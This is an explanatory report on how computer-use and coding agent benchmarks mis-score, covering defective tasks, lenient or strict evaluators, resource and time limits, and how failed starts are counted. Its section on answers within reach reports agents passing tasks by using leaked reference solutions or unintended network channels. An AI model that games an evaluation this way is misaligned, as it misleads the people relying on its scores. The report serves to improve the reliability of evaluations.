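Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, although its developers had reviewed it extensively before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve broke because something outside the task changed, such as a package version, and eight had problems with the environment or its resource limits. Some tasks had more than one defect.

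The researchers tested 19 agents before and after the repairs. Agents' scores changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On one of them, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

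### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

In November 2025, Epoch AI announced a task-by-task review of OSWorld. It covered the version in the benchmark's main repository some time after the large July 2025 repair. That version had 361 tasks, not counting eight that need Google Drive. One reviewer classified every task, and the other checked a random sample. The published percentages are based on the rates at which both agreed.

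| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Serious errors that make the task invalid | About 10% |
| Reliance on live data from the internet | About 10% |
| Can be done with only a terminal | About 15% |
| Terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the mouse and keyboard work | About another 30% |

The serious errors could raise or lower a score. One task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the evaluator also requires a time of noon on both days. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet magnified to 260%, and the evaluator accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

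The errors make the highest scores hard to interpret. The best result on OSWorld-Verified is now about 90%, and no agent could score much higher if none of the invalid tasks could be passed. But lenient evaluators pass some agents that should fail, and the maintainers may have fixed other invalid tasks since the review.

Epoch AI also found that about 10% of the instructions had changed since July 2025. Two scores labelled "OSWorld" may therefore come from different sets of tasks, even if both teams used the repaired benchmark.

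Classifying errors also requires judgement. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer found the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other thought its intended meaning was reasonably clear. Reviewers who were more familiar with the usual standards for slides or code found the instructions unclear less often.

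### 150 failures, checked again

Epoch AI examined the tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues checked whether the agent was at fault in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
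| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

One of the broken OSWorld tasks involved the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, had no detected errors. Its evaluators check specific records and fields.

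Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. At the overall rates in this sample, about four of its 40 failures would really be successes and about two would be broken tasks. The corrected score would be about 64 out of 98, or 65%. This assumes that all 60 passes were deserved. Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not detect undeserved passes.

The 15.3% is also a rough estimate. With 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples are too small to rank individual benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those where the models disagreed. Among those 104, the share that each model or group considered wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

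An audit that also looked for undeserved passes found that faults more often made evaluators too lenient than too strict. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating evaluators, examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Running test solutions confirmed that the evaluators for 27 tasks either accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Of 158 individual findings, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made one too strict. Most of the rest were crashes or missing checks. One lenient evaluator, for a biology task, gave credit for each correct gene but took nothing off for wrong ones. A lenient evaluator inflates published scores only if agents submit the kind of wrong answer it accepts.

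### When more memory makes the test easier

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

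Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts to setting no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

- **From the recommended amount to three times as much,** infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The scores changed by no more than chance could explain, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.
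- **From three times the amount to no limit,** errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, to 0.5%, but the success rate rose by almost four points.

Even if every crash avoided in the second range had become a success, that would account for only 1.6 of the four points. The rest came from approaches that are impossible under a tighter limit, such as installing large packages or running tests that use a lot of memory. So above roughly three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity made the tasks easier as well as preventing crashes.

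Removing the limits raised the score by six points in total, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic hadn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The threshold of three times the recommendation is therefore specific to Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic advises benchmark developers to find their own threshold by raising the maximum until crashes become rare, while checking that chance could still explain any change in scores. It also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the settings are known to match.

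Time limits can have an even larger effect. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, Harbor's own agent. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Much of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from working faster, which may matter to a user in a hurry, rather than from being able to solve more tasks.

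Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting resource limits and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so frontier models now rarely run out of time. But the score therefore hardly reflects speed or cost. On the leaderboard, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes), while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### Answers within reach

An environment can also inflate a score if it contains the solution or lets the agent reach it over the network. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek found that tasks can appear solved when the agent got the answers through unintended channels.

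*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long coding tasks, compared sealed environments with ones that left leaked answers accessible. The pass rate was 50.0% in the sealed environments and 65.0% in the unsealed ones. Of the 39 successful attempts in the unsealed environments, 19 used leaked material. Those 19 were 32% of the 60 attempts, about twice the 15-point rise in the pass rate, so some of them would probably have succeeded without it. With only 60 attempts, the size of the effect is uncertain.

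*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Its developers found reference solutions in the containers for tasks in several programming languages. The image-building software had removed later versions of the code only from Python projects. The developers ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after cleaning the containers. No model scored higher afterward. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

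Each model had only one run in each condition, so a two-point fall could be chance, but chance alone is much less likely to explain why none of the eight improved. The leak also distorted comparisons between models, because some scores fell more than others. Opus 4.7's score relative to Qwen 3.6-flash was six points better before the cleanup than after.

### What a result should state

To repeat a test, another team needs the environment's settings as well as the names of the model and the benchmark. For an invented benchmark of 100 tasks like the date repair, the record might look like this:

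| Setting | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image version | The release and a digest, an identifier calculated from the image's contents | Release 2.1, with a list of 100 digests |
| Resource limits | Processor cores, guaranteed memory and the maximum before the platform kills the environment | 2 cores, 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB maximum |
| Time limits | The limit for the agent and for the tests, and whether waiting for the model counts | 60 minutes including the model's time, then 10 minutes for the tests |
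| Network access | What the agent can reach | One Python package mirror, with releases up to a fixed date |
| Retries | Which events lead to another attempt, and how many are allowed | Up to three, only for failures before the agent's first action |
| Failed starts | How many occurred and how they affect the score | 5 of 100, all successfully restarted |

The evaluator needs a version number too. Snorkel AI already lists results for Terminal-Bench 4.1, and under the benchmark's numbering rules, the change from 4.0 means old attempts need regrading. If a task measures a program's speed, the record should also include whether other environments were using the machine, since TideSand's tests showed that this can change the score of an identical solution.

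Environments that fail to start are easy to overlook because the published score may not show them. Suppose five of 100 environments don't start and the agent passes 60 of the other 95 tasks.

| Treatment of the five failed starts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 ÷ 100 | 60.0% |
| Leave them out | 60 ÷ 95 | 63.2% |
| Run them again, and the agent passes three | 63 ÷ 100 | 63.0% |

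With 60 successes, the score differs by more than three points depending on whether failed starts are counted. The gap is wider for a stronger agent. With 90 successes, the score would be 90.0% if the failed starts were counted and 94.7% if they weren't.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. A second agent with no failed starts that passes 62 tasks would rank above the first agent if the first agent's score is reported as 60.0%, but below it if the score is reported as 63.2%.

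Running the five tasks again is usually the fairest option. Leaving them out may remove a particular kind of task, because environments don't fail at random. In *TerminalWorld*, for example, the containers that took too long to start had resource-intensive images.

Papers differ in how they count environment failures. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) counted container and installation errors as failures in its totals. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of managing computer infrastructure, discards and repeats an attempt if the environment fails before the agent begins. After that point, any damage the agent causes counts against it, so it can't get another attempt by breaking its environment. If the damage prevents the evaluator from running, the attempt scores zero.

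Running out of memory is harder to classify. Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their memory limits as infrastructure errors, whereas *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up programs, counts them as the agent's failures. Either rule can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one was used and how much memory was available.

Technical failures can be more common than in the example of five failed starts in 100. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed how Terminal-Bench attempts ended, they had to exclude about 27% because of infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes and interrupted connections to the model. *Accelerate Bench* reports 768 scored runs across eight agents and another 349 left unscored because of technical failures, mostly failed calls to the model. It selected the runs to score by completion time and status, not by result.

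Few benchmarks publish such a complete account. Without one, it can be impossible to explain a surprising result, such as the ten-point difference between Docker and CUA-Sandbox.
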